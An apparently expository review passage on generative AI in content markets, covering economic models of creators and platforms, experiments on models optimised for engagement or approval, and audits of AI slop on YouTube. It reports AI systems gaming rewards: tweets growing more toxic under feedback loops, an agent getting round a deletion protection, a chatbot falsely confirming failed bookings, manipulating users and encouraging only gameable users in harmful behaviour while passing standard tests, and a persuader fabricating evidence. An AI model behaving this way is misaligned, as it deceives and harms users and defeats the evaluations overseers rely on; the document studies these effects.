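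Platforms that choose generators for their users can undo that advantage. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) gives an example with two platforms and two equally large groups of users. With two generators available, each platform adopts a different one, and users receive an average quality of 0.85. When a third generator appears that serves both groups fairly well, both platforms switch to it, and the average falls to 0.84. The loss is tiny, but it shows that giving platforms more generators to choose from can lower the quality users receive.

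### Quality and crowding

In Chaimanowong's model, an AI item is as good as a handmade item of the same kind. In other models, AI can change the quality of content, and some of them reach more favorable conclusions. In *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, for instance, AI content always costs less than human work but may be better or worse.

The University of Florida's *“AI slop” hurts consumers and creators. But high-quality AI could help both* (2026) describes a model by Tianxin Zou, Zijun Shi and Yue Wu in which the effect of AI-generated content depends on how good the AI is. Middling AI lets novices flood the platform with barely acceptable items. These crowd the recommendations, so viewers find less worth watching and professionals find it harder to reach them. If AI becomes good enough, viewers gain from better content everywhere, and professionals can use AI to improve their own work.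 The harm from middling AI depends on viewers being unable to tell who made what. Zou says that if viewers could identify professional work, they could go straight to it, so he and his colleagues favour labels.

*Pandora Box or Golden Fleece* (2025) models creators who set their own prices and finds that AI tools can raise quality but lower creativity, so consumers don't always benefit.

In *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) assume that crowding hurts every viewer, even those who watch only human work. Each viewer loses *β* ln(1 + *ηD*), where *D* is the amount of AI content, *η* is a scaling factor and *β* is how much clutter bothers people. More AI content always raises total welfare when *β* is low, but eventually lowers it when *β* is high. Human work of middling quality also disappears, because making something slightly better than AI costs far more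 than the improvement is worth. The welfare result depends almost entirely on *β*, which Zhang and Zhang don't measure on any platform. Crowding is milder in Chaimanowong's model, where surplus items take engagement from others of the same kind but don't affect other viewers.

### Whether human work survives

Generators learn from human work, so a market that drives out human creators may also make the generators worse. *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) models this dependence. In the model, the generator's output on a topic grows with the amount that people have made on it, and each creator attracts attention in proportion to their share of all the content.

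Yao and colleagues model a single topic in which every creator can switch to free AI. They find an equilibrium in which the least efficient creators switch and the most efficient keep working by hand. The outcome depends on the number of creators as well as the strength of the AI. If the number of creators grows much faster than the available attention, all but a few of the most efficient end up using AI. In simulations, a stronger generator reduced the total output and earnings of human creators, but those who remained did better on average, partly because they were the most efficient to begin with and partly because they had fewer rivals. They also moved from popular topics to niche ones, where the generator had less human work to learn from.

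With several topics, the market may never settle. Yao and colleagues give an example with two creators. The first switches to AI, so the second cuts back. The generator then has less to train on and gets worse, so the first creator goes back to making content by hand. The second then switches to AI, and the cycle continues.

The optimistic part of this result depends heavily on the assumption that if people stopped making content on a topic, the generator would produce nothing on it either. Under that assumption AI can't replace everyone, but a generator that had already learned enough from older work wouldn't face that limit. *How to Strategize Human Content Creation in the Era of GenAI?* (2024) reaches a harsher conclusion for some domains, where human creation on every topic eventually stops and a creator can only try to delay this.

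Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Content Creation with Spillovers*, consider creators who all use AI and so benefit from each other's effort. These spillovers raise quality, but they also give creators a reason to leave the effort to others. Two common ways of allocating attention, giving it all to the best item or dividing it in proportion to quality, can leave the market with no stable outcome. Their alternative rewards each creator at a fixed rate for the quality of their own work, regardless of what rivals achieve.

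Ohayon and colleagues prove that their scheme always has an equilibrium that every creator likes at least as much as any other, but creators could still get stuck in a worse one. Suppose two creators each choose an effort between 0 and 1, and full effort costs 0.3. The quality of each creator's work is their own effort times (0.4 + 0.4 × the other's effort), and each receives half the value of their own quality. If the other creator makes a full effort, doing the same earns 0.4, for a profit of 0.1. If the other makes none, a full effort earns only 0.2 and loses money. It is therefore stable for both to make a full effort, and also for neither to make any. The scheme also requires the platform to measure quality.

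Evidence from one art website fits the gloomier predictions better. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) examines anime and manga art posted on Pixiv around the launch of a major image generator in October 2022. Creators' output and viewers' attention both fell significantly after the launch. Highly productive and professional creators were among those who produced less, whereas Yao and colleagues' simulations suggest that the most efficient creators should eventually produce more. The Pixiv results and the simulations aren't directly comparable, since the simulations describe a market that has finished adjusting. Chaimanowong adds that the loss of attention was particularly large for artists who didn't adopt AI. His own model has no such artists, because everyone in it is equally free to use the generator.

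## Experiments in which a fixed model learns from audience reactions

Besides choosing among a model's drafts, a creator can put the model's earlier posts back into the prompt and ask for better ones. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) showed that such a loop can make a model's output more harmful without further training.

In-context reward hacking occurs when a model gets better at its assigned objective and causes harmful side effects along the way. "Reward hacking" is an older term for scoring well on a measure without doing what the system's designers wanted, and "in-context" means that it happens through the prompt.

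### Two kinds of refinement

Pan, Jones and colleagues describe two processes. In output refinement, the loop changes a piece of text:

1. The model writes a tweet on a given topic.
2. Software puts the tweet into the next prompt and asks for a more engaging version.
3. The new version replaces the old one, and the cycle repeats.

Each revision may be small. A mild complaint about airlines could become a sarcastic one, then an insult aimed at a named executive, without anyone prompting the model for an insult.

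In policy refinement, the loop changes what an agent does. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent told to delete every to-do item with "Test" in its title. When it failed to delete a protected item, the agent tried, without being asked, to get around the protection by changing the item's status. An agent running a social media account might respond the same way to a spam filter that blocked its post.

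### The tweet experiment

Pan, Jones and colleagues had language models try to raise engagement on Twitter and found that toxicity rose with it. According to their conference slides, both kinds of refinement increased with more rounds of feedback.

Wan and colleagues repeated the tweet task in 2026 with the original topics and prompts. They used the two OpenAI models from the original study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and added Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B. A separate copy of GPT-3.5 compared tweets in pairs and chose the more engaging one. Perspective, a Google tool, estimated the tweets' toxicity.

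For each run, Wan and colleagues calculated Kendall's rank correlation between the round number and the toxicity score. It is based on whether the later tweet in each pair of rounds was more toxic. If four successive tweets score 0.10, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.15, the later tweet is more toxic in five of the six pairs and less toxic in one, so the correlation is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The table shows the share of runs with a positive correlation, which would be about 50% if toxicity fluctuated at random.

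| Model | No safeguard | Model checks each tweet | Prompt puts safety first | LCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 59% | 42% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 74% | 70% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69% | 60% | 35% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85% | 58% | 70% | 53% |

Without safeguards, the average trend was upward and statistically significant for all four models, though GPT-3.5 was barely above 50%. The test statistics imply small samples of about 50 runs for GPT-4 and 20 for Llama. The measure also records only the direction of change, so a run that rose from 0.10 to 0.15 counts the same as one that rose from 0.10 to 0.80. The table therefore can't show how nasty the tweets became.

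The re-run confirms the original result and extends it to two more model families. All four models date from before 2025, so the re-run does not show how the models of 2025 and 2026 would behave.

### Larger models and better prompts

On their conference poster, Pan, Jones and colleagues report that neither larger models nor better prompts solved the problem. People may forget to state a safety requirement, and models don't always follow the ones they are given. Larger models didn't help in the re-run either, where toxicity rose more often with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, and most often with the 405-billion-parameter Llama.

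Its results on prompts are more mixed. Telling GPT-4 to put safety above helpfulness made little difference, but the same instruction halved the figure for Qwen. A more specific prompt worked better on GPT-4. Wan and colleagues had the model list what to avoid in tweets on the topic, and adding that list to the task cut the share of runs with rising toxicity from 76% to 42%. However, whoever wrote the prompt had already identified harmful content as the danger, a step that Pan, Jones and colleagues expect people to forget. With GPT-3.5, the list also stopped engagement from rising consistently, so an account owner paid by the view would have a reason to leave it out.

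LCO, Wan and colleagues' own method, combines such a list with a search through several drafts. Engagement kept rising under LCO, while toxicity no longer showed a significant upward trend in any of the models. The comparison favours LCO, though, because LCO uses Perspective scores to decide which drafts to combine and which to rewrite, and the experiment also uses Perspective to measure toxicity.

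### Why a one-shot test misses the effect

Suppose a safety tester asks a model for one tweet on each of 100 topics and finds almost nothing toxic. All of these tweets come from the first round, so they don't show what the model writes when its own fifth draft is in the prompt. Testing another 1,000 topics the same way wouldn't show this either. The tester could write a fifth draft by hand, but would have to guess what the model would have produced.

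Pan, Jones and colleagues therefore recommend running tests for more rounds, simulating several feedback loops at once and adding unusual events such as software errors. Wan and colleagues' results suggest that the last two changes don't always expose more harm. In their policy-refinement test, GPT-3.5 acted unsafely in 10% of tasks without errors and 32% with up to two errors, but only 8% with up to three, perhaps because it gave up sooner. GPT-4's rate didn't rise with errors.

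For the tweet task, Wan and colleagues also set up a competition between four copies of the same model. In each of ten rounds, every copy wrote a tweet, GPT-3.5 picked the most engaging, and all four copies started the next round from the winner. Toxicity rose in 69% of the GPT-4 runs and 50% of the GPT-3.5 runs. The GPT-4 figure is slightly lower than the 76% for GPT-4 working alone, although the researchers take it as a sign that competition strongly reinforces harm.

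That comparison also raises doubts about what the models were learning from. In the single-model version, Wan and colleagues say the model received only the previous tweet and a request to make it more engaging. Votes were used only to measure the result. The rise in toxicity therefore came from repeatedly applying what the model already produced when asked for engaging text. In the competition, GPT-3.5's votes did determine each winner, but rising toxicity was no more common than in the single-model version.

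### A model as the audience

No Twitter users voted in these runs, and a language model's preferences may differ from people's. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested how much they can differ. One copy of a model edited college application essays, and another copy scored each version and suggested improvements. After five rounds of editing, 23 paid readers with a humanities background scored the same essays against the same criteria, with three readers per essay.

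When GPT-3.5 was both writer and judge, the judge's scores climbed well above the readers', and the readers' scores fell in the last round. A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one essay at a time gave scores close to the readers'. The gap between the original judge and the readers also became statistically insignificant when the writer and judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts. A model therefore seems to become a worse judge when it shares the writer's history. The judge in the tweet experiment may have avoided this problem because it was a separate copy, but predicting what strangers will click on is harder than marking an essay against set criteria.

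Pan, He and colleagues found a smaller gap with GPT-4 in the essay task, while larger models didn't help in the tweet task. These findings may be compatible because the two experiments measure different failures. In the essay task, hacking means that the judge's score rises without the essay improving. In the tweet task, it means that engagement rises while something else gets worse. A more capable model could write better essays and also be better at provoking people.

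Simulated audiences have other limitations. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) warns that results may depend on the model and the prompt, and cites evidence that language models favour longer text even when it is no better. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), simulated users responded to changes in a news feed in the same direction as people but not to the same degree. They strongly favoured items at the top, as people do, but people scroll through a feed, while a model reads the whole feed as one long text.

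### Agents without an instruction to seek engagement

In the tweet experiment, researchers told the model to raise engagement, so the results can't show whether a model would pick up that goal from the reactions alone. Some evidence comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-like network launched in January 2026 where only AI agents post, comment and vote. The agents' owners may have given them various instructions, but no researcher told them all to seek votes.

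Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, divided each agent's posts into consecutive batches of, for example, ten. They checked whether each batch was closer, in meaning and in wording, to the best-scoring 30% of the previous batch than to the worst-scoring 30%. As a baseline, they repeated the calculation with the scores shuffled. The real and shuffled results were almost identical, so the agents showed no sign of moving towards what had earned votes.

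*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. The study compared the posts of 9,214 agents with the agents' descriptions of themselves. After an agent's most upvoted post, its later posts matched its description less well in 71% of cases. But the match also declined over an agent's first week regardless of votes, and the study didn't compare the change after the most upvoted post with the change after an ordinary one. More than half of all posts in the data were near-identical commands for trading a token, most of them published on a single day. An agent that posted these commands would seem to have drifted from its description whether or not anyone had upvoted it. Li and colleagues' test is stronger because it used a shuffled baseline.

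Moltbook is still a weak test of whether agents can learn from an audience, because its votes carry so little information. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), 53.9% of posts received no upvotes, and downvotes were even rarer. The agents might have learned more from replies. In *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026) found that negative posts drew many more replies than neutral or positive ones, but most of those replies were neutral. They also found little evidence that negativity spread from one day to the next.

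An audience of agents may not reward toxicity. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examined another network of AI accounts and found that toxic accounts attracted slightly more engagement than others. Yet 80% of the toxic accounts got slightly more engagement from their non-toxic posts, so most would have become less toxic if they had adjusted their posts to increase engagement. The other 20% got far more engagement from toxic posts and would have become more toxic.

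### A simulated platform with AI-advised creators

Creators can also use a fixed model as an adviser. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) simulated a video platform on which GPT-4 received a creator's profile, recent results and current trends. GPT-4 then returned a three-day plan with themes, hashtags, captions and prompts for viewers to follow or comment. Creators without GPT-4 followed a fixed three-day template. The share of creators assigned to GPT-4 was 0%, 20%, 50% or 100%.

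The table shows averages over 24 runs for each type of planning. The Gini coefficient measures concentration and ranges from 0, when every creator gets the same amount, to 1, when one creator gets everything. Gifts are virtual presents that earn creators money.

| Outcome | Fixed template | GPT-4 advice |
|---|---|---|
| Average watch time (seconds) | 9.68 | 9.67 |
| Gift income (virtual coins) | 5,491 | 5,690 |
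| Concentration of views (Gini) | 0.953 | 0.942 |
| Concentration of gift income (Gini) | 0.624 | 0.584 |

Watch time didn't change. Gift income rose by 3.6%, but it varied so much between runs that the rise could easily be chance. The evidence for the fall in concentration is somewhat stronger, and income inequality fell steadily as more creators received advice. The GPT-4 averages include the runs with 0% adoption, which probably dilutes any effect.

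In a second experiment, the platform used GPT-4 to predict which hashtags would become popular and promoted them early. Average watch time rose from 9.66 to 9.79 seconds, and the concentration of views rose from 0.886 to 0.964. When the same model advised creators instead, income in the simulation was spread slightly more evenly.

Zhang and colleagues' simulation represents each video as a set of numbers describing its category, style and appeal, so it can't show whether AI advice makes videos more manipulative. The simulated viewers mostly follow fixed rules about when to swipe away. The advice influences a video's category, hashtags and caption but can't introduce a fake coup or a misleading headline, so the simulation has no equivalent of the gaming tricks in Immorlica and colleagues' model.

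### What a stronger test would look like

A better experiment would show posts to real people and vary the instructions independently of the feedback. All the automated accounts could receive the same neutral task, such as writing a daily post about local history, and half would also be instructed to get as much engagement as possible. Within each half, a third of the accounts would receive no engagement figures for their earlier posts, a third would receive the true figures, and a third would receive the same figures attached to the wrong posts.

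If accounts with the neutral task changed more with true figures than with shuffled ones, the model would be learning from its audience without being told to please it. The shuffled figures serve as a control because seeing any numbers might prompt a model to try to raise them. If accounts told to seek engagement became more toxic even without figures, the cause would be the model's own beliefs about what people like, as in the single-model tweet runs.

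Researchers would need to record accuracy and toxicity as well as engagement, and ask readers the next day whether they were glad to have seen the posts. They could withhold harmful drafts from readers and still include them in the results. With about 58 accounts in each of the six groups, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if toxicity rose in 50% of accounts in one group and 75% in another. Detecting smaller effects would take many more accounts, so it would make sense to generate predictions with simulated readers before testing them on people, as *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* advises.

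## Experiments that train models on audience approval

A developer can use an audience's choices to adjust a model's weights instead of putting earlier posts back into a prompt. The model then writes differently for everyone who uses it afterwards. Three recent experiments did this with simulated audiences and measured the harm that followed. Meta has done it with real audiences but has published much less about harm.

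### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three tasks. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 training items and 1,024 test items. The prompts told the models to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source.

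For each training item, the model wrote two messages, each preceded by some reasoning. GPT-4o-mini then read both messages in the role of each of 20 personas, one of whom was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each persona wrote down its thoughts and chose a message. El and Zou used these reactions in two ways:

- In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model to reproduce the message that most personas preferred, along with the reasoning behind it, and discarded the other message.
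- In text feedback, they did the same but also trained the model to predict what each of the 20 personas had written. A vote tells the model only which post won, whereas a comment might add that the post won because it gave exact figures.

A larger model, GPT-4o, judged harm by answering a yes-or-no question about each test message. It checked sales messages for unfair or deceptive commercial practices, election messages for charged populist phrases such as "take back", and social media posts for encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts. It also checked the election messages and social media posts for disinformation, which El and Zou defined narrowly as any figure that was not in the source, so an invented quotation would not have counted. One trained model, for example, reported 80 deaths in a bombing that, according to the article, had killed at least 78 people.

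The table shows how often simulated users chose the trained model's message over the untrained model's, in percentage points above 50%. It also shows the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged before and after training.

| Task | Model | Method | Gain in win rate | Deception or invented figures | Populist language or unsafe encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | Rejection | 0.1 | 0.91% → 1.43% | – |
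| Sales | Qwen | Text feedback | 0.5 | 0.91% → 1.27% | – |
| Sales | Llama | Rejection | 6.3 | 2.28% → 2.41% | – |
| Sales | Llama | Text feedback | 5.9 | 2.28% → 2.60% | – |
| Elections | Qwen | Rejection | 2.4 | 5.70% → 6.97% | 26.69% → 30.01% |
| Elections | Qwen | Text feedback | 3.0 | 5.70% → 7.23% | 26.69% → 29.87% |
| Elections | Llama | Rejection | 4.2 | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.02% → 24.45% |
| Elections | Llama | Text feedback | 4.9 | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
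| Social media | Qwen | Rejection | 5.4 | 1.66% → 3.97% | 1.60% → 1.69% |
| Social media | Qwen | Text feedback | 7.5 | 1.66% → 4.79% | 1.60% → 1.86% |
| Social media | Llama | Rejection | 2.8 | 7.78% → 6.64% | 0.98% → 1.24% |
| Social media | Llama | Text feedback | 2.4 | 7.78% → 5.53% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

### Checking the headline figures

The abstract of "Moloch's Bargain" pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning gave Llama the 6.3% gain and raised deception by 5.7%. Text feedback raised deception by 14.0% and produced a 5.9% gain. Simulated customers chose the trained model's pitch about 56% of the time, and the gains reflect those choices rather than growth in sales.

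The headline election result combines figures from two models. The 4.9% gain in vote share comes from Llama trained with text feedback, but the 22.3% rise in disinformation and 12.5% rise in populist language come from Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points in vote share. Of the headline results, only the social media figures all come from one model and one method, Qwen with text feedback. El and Zou's abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, contains the same pairings.

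Correct pairings still show gains alongside harms. For example, Llama with text feedback gained 4.9 points in the election task, while its disinformation rose by 26.2% and its populist language by 8.5%. The small absolute numbers are a bigger problem. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o judged each set of messages three times, and in two rounds it flagged exactly 2.54% of pitches both before and after training, so the whole rise comes from the remaining round.

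The evidence that Qwen's disinformation increased on social media is much stronger. The count rose from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49, and the three rounds of judging differed by only 0.2 percentage points. On the same task, Llama's disinformation fell from about 80 posts to 57 while its win rate rose. Judging the same messages three times doesn't show how much the results would change if El and Zou trained the models again.

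A repeat of the experiment used a second audience, described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the country. With this audience, harm rose in 13 of 20 comparisons, compared with 18 of 20 with the original personas, and unsafe encouragement mostly fell. Populist language rose with both models, both methods and both audiences, by between 1.4 and 5.9 percentage points. It is also the least clearly harmful of the behaviors measured, since many candidates use such language without AI. Deceptive sales pitches also increased in every combination, but from such low rates that some of the increases could be noise in the judging. Qwen's disinformation rate after text feedback rose with the second audience as well, from 2.70% to 4.79%.

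People checked 20 of GPT-4o's verdicts on each question and agreed with at least 18, except on unsafe encouragement, where they agreed with 16. That is reassuring for populist language, which is common, but less so for deceptive sales pitches, which are rarer. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged just 1% of honest pitches, those errors would account for nearly half of Llama's starting rate of deceptive pitches, and a check of 20 verdicts could easily miss them.

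The flagged harms can't explain most of the gains. The share of Qwen's posts with invented figures rose by 3.1 points. Even if each additional post with invented figures had turned a certain loss into a certain win, that would account for less than half of the 7.5-point gain in win rate. The rest must have come from changes that weren't flagged as disinformation, such as a livelier style.

El and Zou also tested one model, Llama trained with text feedback, on people. In 925 comparisons, participants said which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy, and they chose the model's version 520 times (56.2%). The simulated customers had chosen it 55.9% of the time, so simulated approval predicted human approval well in this case, although the participants didn't spend any money.

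### Users who can be influenced

The model in El and Zou's experiment had no information about the individual personas. A chatbot often has some information about the person who will rate its answer, and can learn to treat different people differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and simulated users.

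Their training ran in rounds. The model talked to the users, another language model estimated how each user would rate the conversation, and the best- and worst-rated conversations became examples to imitate and avoid. The newly trained model then started the next round, until ratings stopped rising. Williams and colleagues chose four settings where they expected trouble:

- users looking for support with a problem such as addiction or anger
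- users asking the model to book a ticket or a table, when the booking system was broken
- users unsure whether to do something harmful, such as skip vital medication
- users asking about politics

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training in all four settings. In the booking setting, users couldn't see errors themselves and tended to give poor ratings when told about one, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through even when it had failed.

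In the support setting, Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement, while the rest preferred sound advice. A short history of each user in the prompt gave the model clues about which kind it was talking to. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them in harmful behaviour and to advise the others properly. The researchers gave the trained model two almost identical prompts from a chef who had shouted at his staff and his wife. The model suggested looking for the causes of his anger when the history described him as independent, but told him that his wife should be more submissive when it described him as gullible.

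The model earned high ratings from both groups of users by encouraging the 2% who approved of encouragement and giving sound advice to the 98% who preferred it. If it had treated everyone the same way, it would have lost the approval of one group.

The harm was also hard to find. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Most scores barely changed, even after training in which every user was gameable. When 2% were, the trained model scored no differently from the original. The test questions lack the user histories that set off the harmful behaviour. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training improved the test scores but left most of the harm in the support setting, which made the scores more misleading.

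Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but it failed in two ways. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying and instead talked users out of booking, for example by warning one that reading subtitles at a film festival could be tiring. The filter often missed this manipulation. In the support and political settings, the filter flagged most harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from borderline ones that passed.

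The experiment shows what a model can learn from users who reward harm, but it doesn't measure how many such users exist. The researchers wrote the prompts that made some simulated users reward harm. No real people took part, partly because giving them a model like this could be unethical.

### Training a model to persuade

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, with a larger Qwen model as a juror. The prosecutor's reward was essentially the rise in the juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted. The prosecutor was given a fixed list of evidence, which made fabrication easier to detect.

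When a sceptical juror started at 10% belief, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model raised that belief by 49 percentage points. After 100 training steps, the model raised it by 86 points and made more than six fabricated claims per trial, up from about one. Sound logical arguments were also associated with larger shifts in belief, but the reward didn't distinguish them from fabrications.

This effect is far larger than the ones El and Zou found. The training was also more intensive. The prosecutor kept producing new arguments and learning from the response, while El and Zou made a single pass through a fixed set of winning messages. The tasks differ too much to say how much of the gap the training explains.

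Instructions to avoid dishonest tactics helped at first, but their effect faded as training continued. Changing the reward worked better. Wei, Desai and colleagues deducted 0.3 for each misleading or coercive tactic, so a tactic increased the total reward only if it raised the juror's belief by more than 30 percentage points. The average number of such tactics fell by more than half, but the models were also much less persuasive than those trained without the penalty. The same model imposed the penalties and measured the improvement, so some of the improvement may reflect tactics that it did not detect.

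The researchers trained models to recognise fabricated claims almost perfectly, but the models used about as many dishonest tactics as before.

### Advertisements trained on clicks

Researchers were training models to write advertisements that people would click on well before ChatGPT, according to the survey *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023). Meta has since tested the idea on a large scale. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that offers advertisers several rewrites of their text.

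Jiang and colleagues collected pairs of past Facebook advertisements that had the same advertiser, image and target audience but different wording. They trained a scoring model to predict which text in each pair had the higher click-through rate, the share of views that led to a click. They then trained the writing model to produce texts that scored well, with penalties for texts that were too long or strayed too far from its original style.

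The test ran for ten weeks in early 2024 and covered 34,849 advertisers in the United States. Meta randomly gave each one either AdLlama or an earlier model trained only to imitate good examples. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate, about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13% for this increase, so the effect could be very small or about twice the reported size.

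Better wording may not fully explain the higher click-through rate. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, an average of 19.9 compared with 16.8, and Facebook's delivery system favours the variations that perform best. Having more to choose from could have raised the click-through rate even if the average text was no better. Advertisers also decided which suggestions to use, and could have rejected any that misdescribed their products.

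Jiang and colleagues report clicks, views, and the numbers of advertisements and variations. They don't report whether the texts were accurate or whether the people who clicked were glad they had. They didn't train on purchases, because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. The experiment is good evidence that training on clicks gets more clicks from real people, but it provides no evidence either way about deception.

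### A chatbot trained on hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its chatbot on user approval. Users of Meta AI can attach a heart to an answer, and do so about once in a thousand messages. The researchers trained a model to predict which answers would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, giving the predicted hearts no weight, a small weight or a larger one, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety.

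| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from real users | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers in safety tests | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Small | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Larger | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. The 28% increase means roughly 1,280 hearts per million answers instead of 1,000. The significance test treats every prompt as independent, although one person can send many. The 9.7% increase was only just significant on that assumption, so it may not be reliable.

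The helpfulness and safety scores come from separate tests without live users. The drop in helpfulness is a prediction by another model trained on experts' judgements, and users may not have noticed it.

The model trained most strongly on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still talking. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often leave one at the end of a pleasant conversation. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Training on approval doesn't necessarily make a model keep people talking, because the result depends on which signal the company chooses.

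Han and colleagues found that the heart-predicting model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. That gives some reason to worry about accuracy, but they don't report how often each chatbot made false statements.

### From direct training to ordinary use

The simulated experiments show that training a model on approval can make it less honest, even when it is instructed to be truthful. Meta's experiments show that such training can win more approval from real people. None of the studies shows that training on real people's reactions made a model's statements less accurate, and the closest evidence is the fall in the chatbot's helpfulness score.

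Most ordinary creators only choose among a model's outputs, which limits how common a rare fault can become in the posts they publish. Before training, Qwen invented figures in 1.66% of its posts. If a creator had it write two independent drafts of each post and the audience always preferred a draft with an invented figure, 3.3% of published posts would contain one. Three drafts would raise this to 4.9%, but an audience is unlikely to prefer invented figures every time. Training with text feedback raised the rate to 4.79% without any selection between drafts.

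The simulated audiences also had little opportunity to punish a lie, because El and Zou's personas chose between two messages and never received the product. A real customer who finds that a "silicone" phone case is made of something else can return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou accept that real users, who can draw on outside knowledge, might penalise fabrications and so reduce the harm. This protection is weaker on social media, where someone who shares a false death toll may never learn that it was wrong.

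In other respects, a real market could be worse than the experiments. Creators can copy each other's successes for months, while El and Zou's models went through one round of training and competed only against their own drafts. Direct training is also available outside large companies. El and Zou used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o-mini on the sales and social media tasks, and OpenAI refused only the election data.

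Meta's advertising experiment could have supplied much of the missing evidence. Checking one advertisement from each of about 3,800 advertisers per group would have given an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false claims from 2% to 3% of advertisements, and each group had more than four times that many advertisers.

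## Audits of what AI content is shown, watched and paid for

Researchers outside the platforms don't control what users see, so they can't run experiments like Meta's. They count what is public, such as channels, views, likes and the items that turn up in a test account's feed. These counts relate to four different things, though people often read them as a single measure of success. Exposure is how often a platform puts an item in front of someone. Viewing is how much of it that person watches, liking is whether they enjoy it, and benefit is whether they are better off for having seen it. A clip that the user swipes away as soon as it starts to play has only had exposure.

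### Kapwing's survey of YouTube

The broadest count is Kapwing's *AI Slop Report*, which uses data from October 2025. Researchers at Kapwing, a video-editing company, manually checked the 100 top trending YouTube channels in every country, about 15,000 in all. They found 278 that contained only AI slop, according to Ammon News' *More than 20% of videos shown to new YouTube users*. Together these channels had more than 63 billion views, 221 million subscribers and an estimated income of about $117 million a year.

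The 278 channels make up 1.9% of the sample, but AI's share of YouTube could be different, because the sample takes 100 channels from every country, whatever its population, and leaves out unpopular AI channels. Their 63 billion views can't be converted into a share of viewing without the total views of the other 14,700 or so channels. Kapwing cites a *Guardian* analysis in which nearly one in ten of the fastest-growing channels showed only AI content. The two figures are compatible, because ranking channels by growth favours new ones.

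A few popular channels account for much of the total. South Korea's 11 AI slop channels had 8.45 billion views, the most of any country. One of those channels got 2.02 billion views from 140 videos, most of them about cute pets defeating wild animals. Spain's eight channels had the most subscribers, 20.2 million, but one channel of quizzes in which Jesus has to beat Satan or the Grinch had enough of them to keep Spain ahead of the United States.

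The researchers also had to judge quality and motive, since Kapwing defines slop as "careless, low-quality" content that people distribute to farm views or sway opinion. In describing its methods, Kapwing gives no test for recognising AI videos and doesn't report how often two researchers agreed.

The income figures come from Social Blade, a website that estimates YouTube earnings from public view counts. Kapwing used the midpoint of the range it gives for each channel. The most-viewed channel, India's Bandar Apna Dost, puts a realistic monkey in human situations. It had 2.07 billion views and an estimated income of $4.25 million a year, or about $2 per thousand views. The South Korean pet channel's estimated income per view is almost exactly the same, although real advertising rates vary widely between countries.

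Rates vary between formats too. In YouTube's hypothetical example, a Short earned its creator about 40 cents per thousand views. At that rate the monkey channel would have made about $840,000. The $117 million estimate also assumes that every channel earns advertising money. For both reasons, it could be several times higher than what YouTube paid. It leaves out income from other sources, though, and the pet channel's profile appears to carry an affiliate link to the retailer Coupang.

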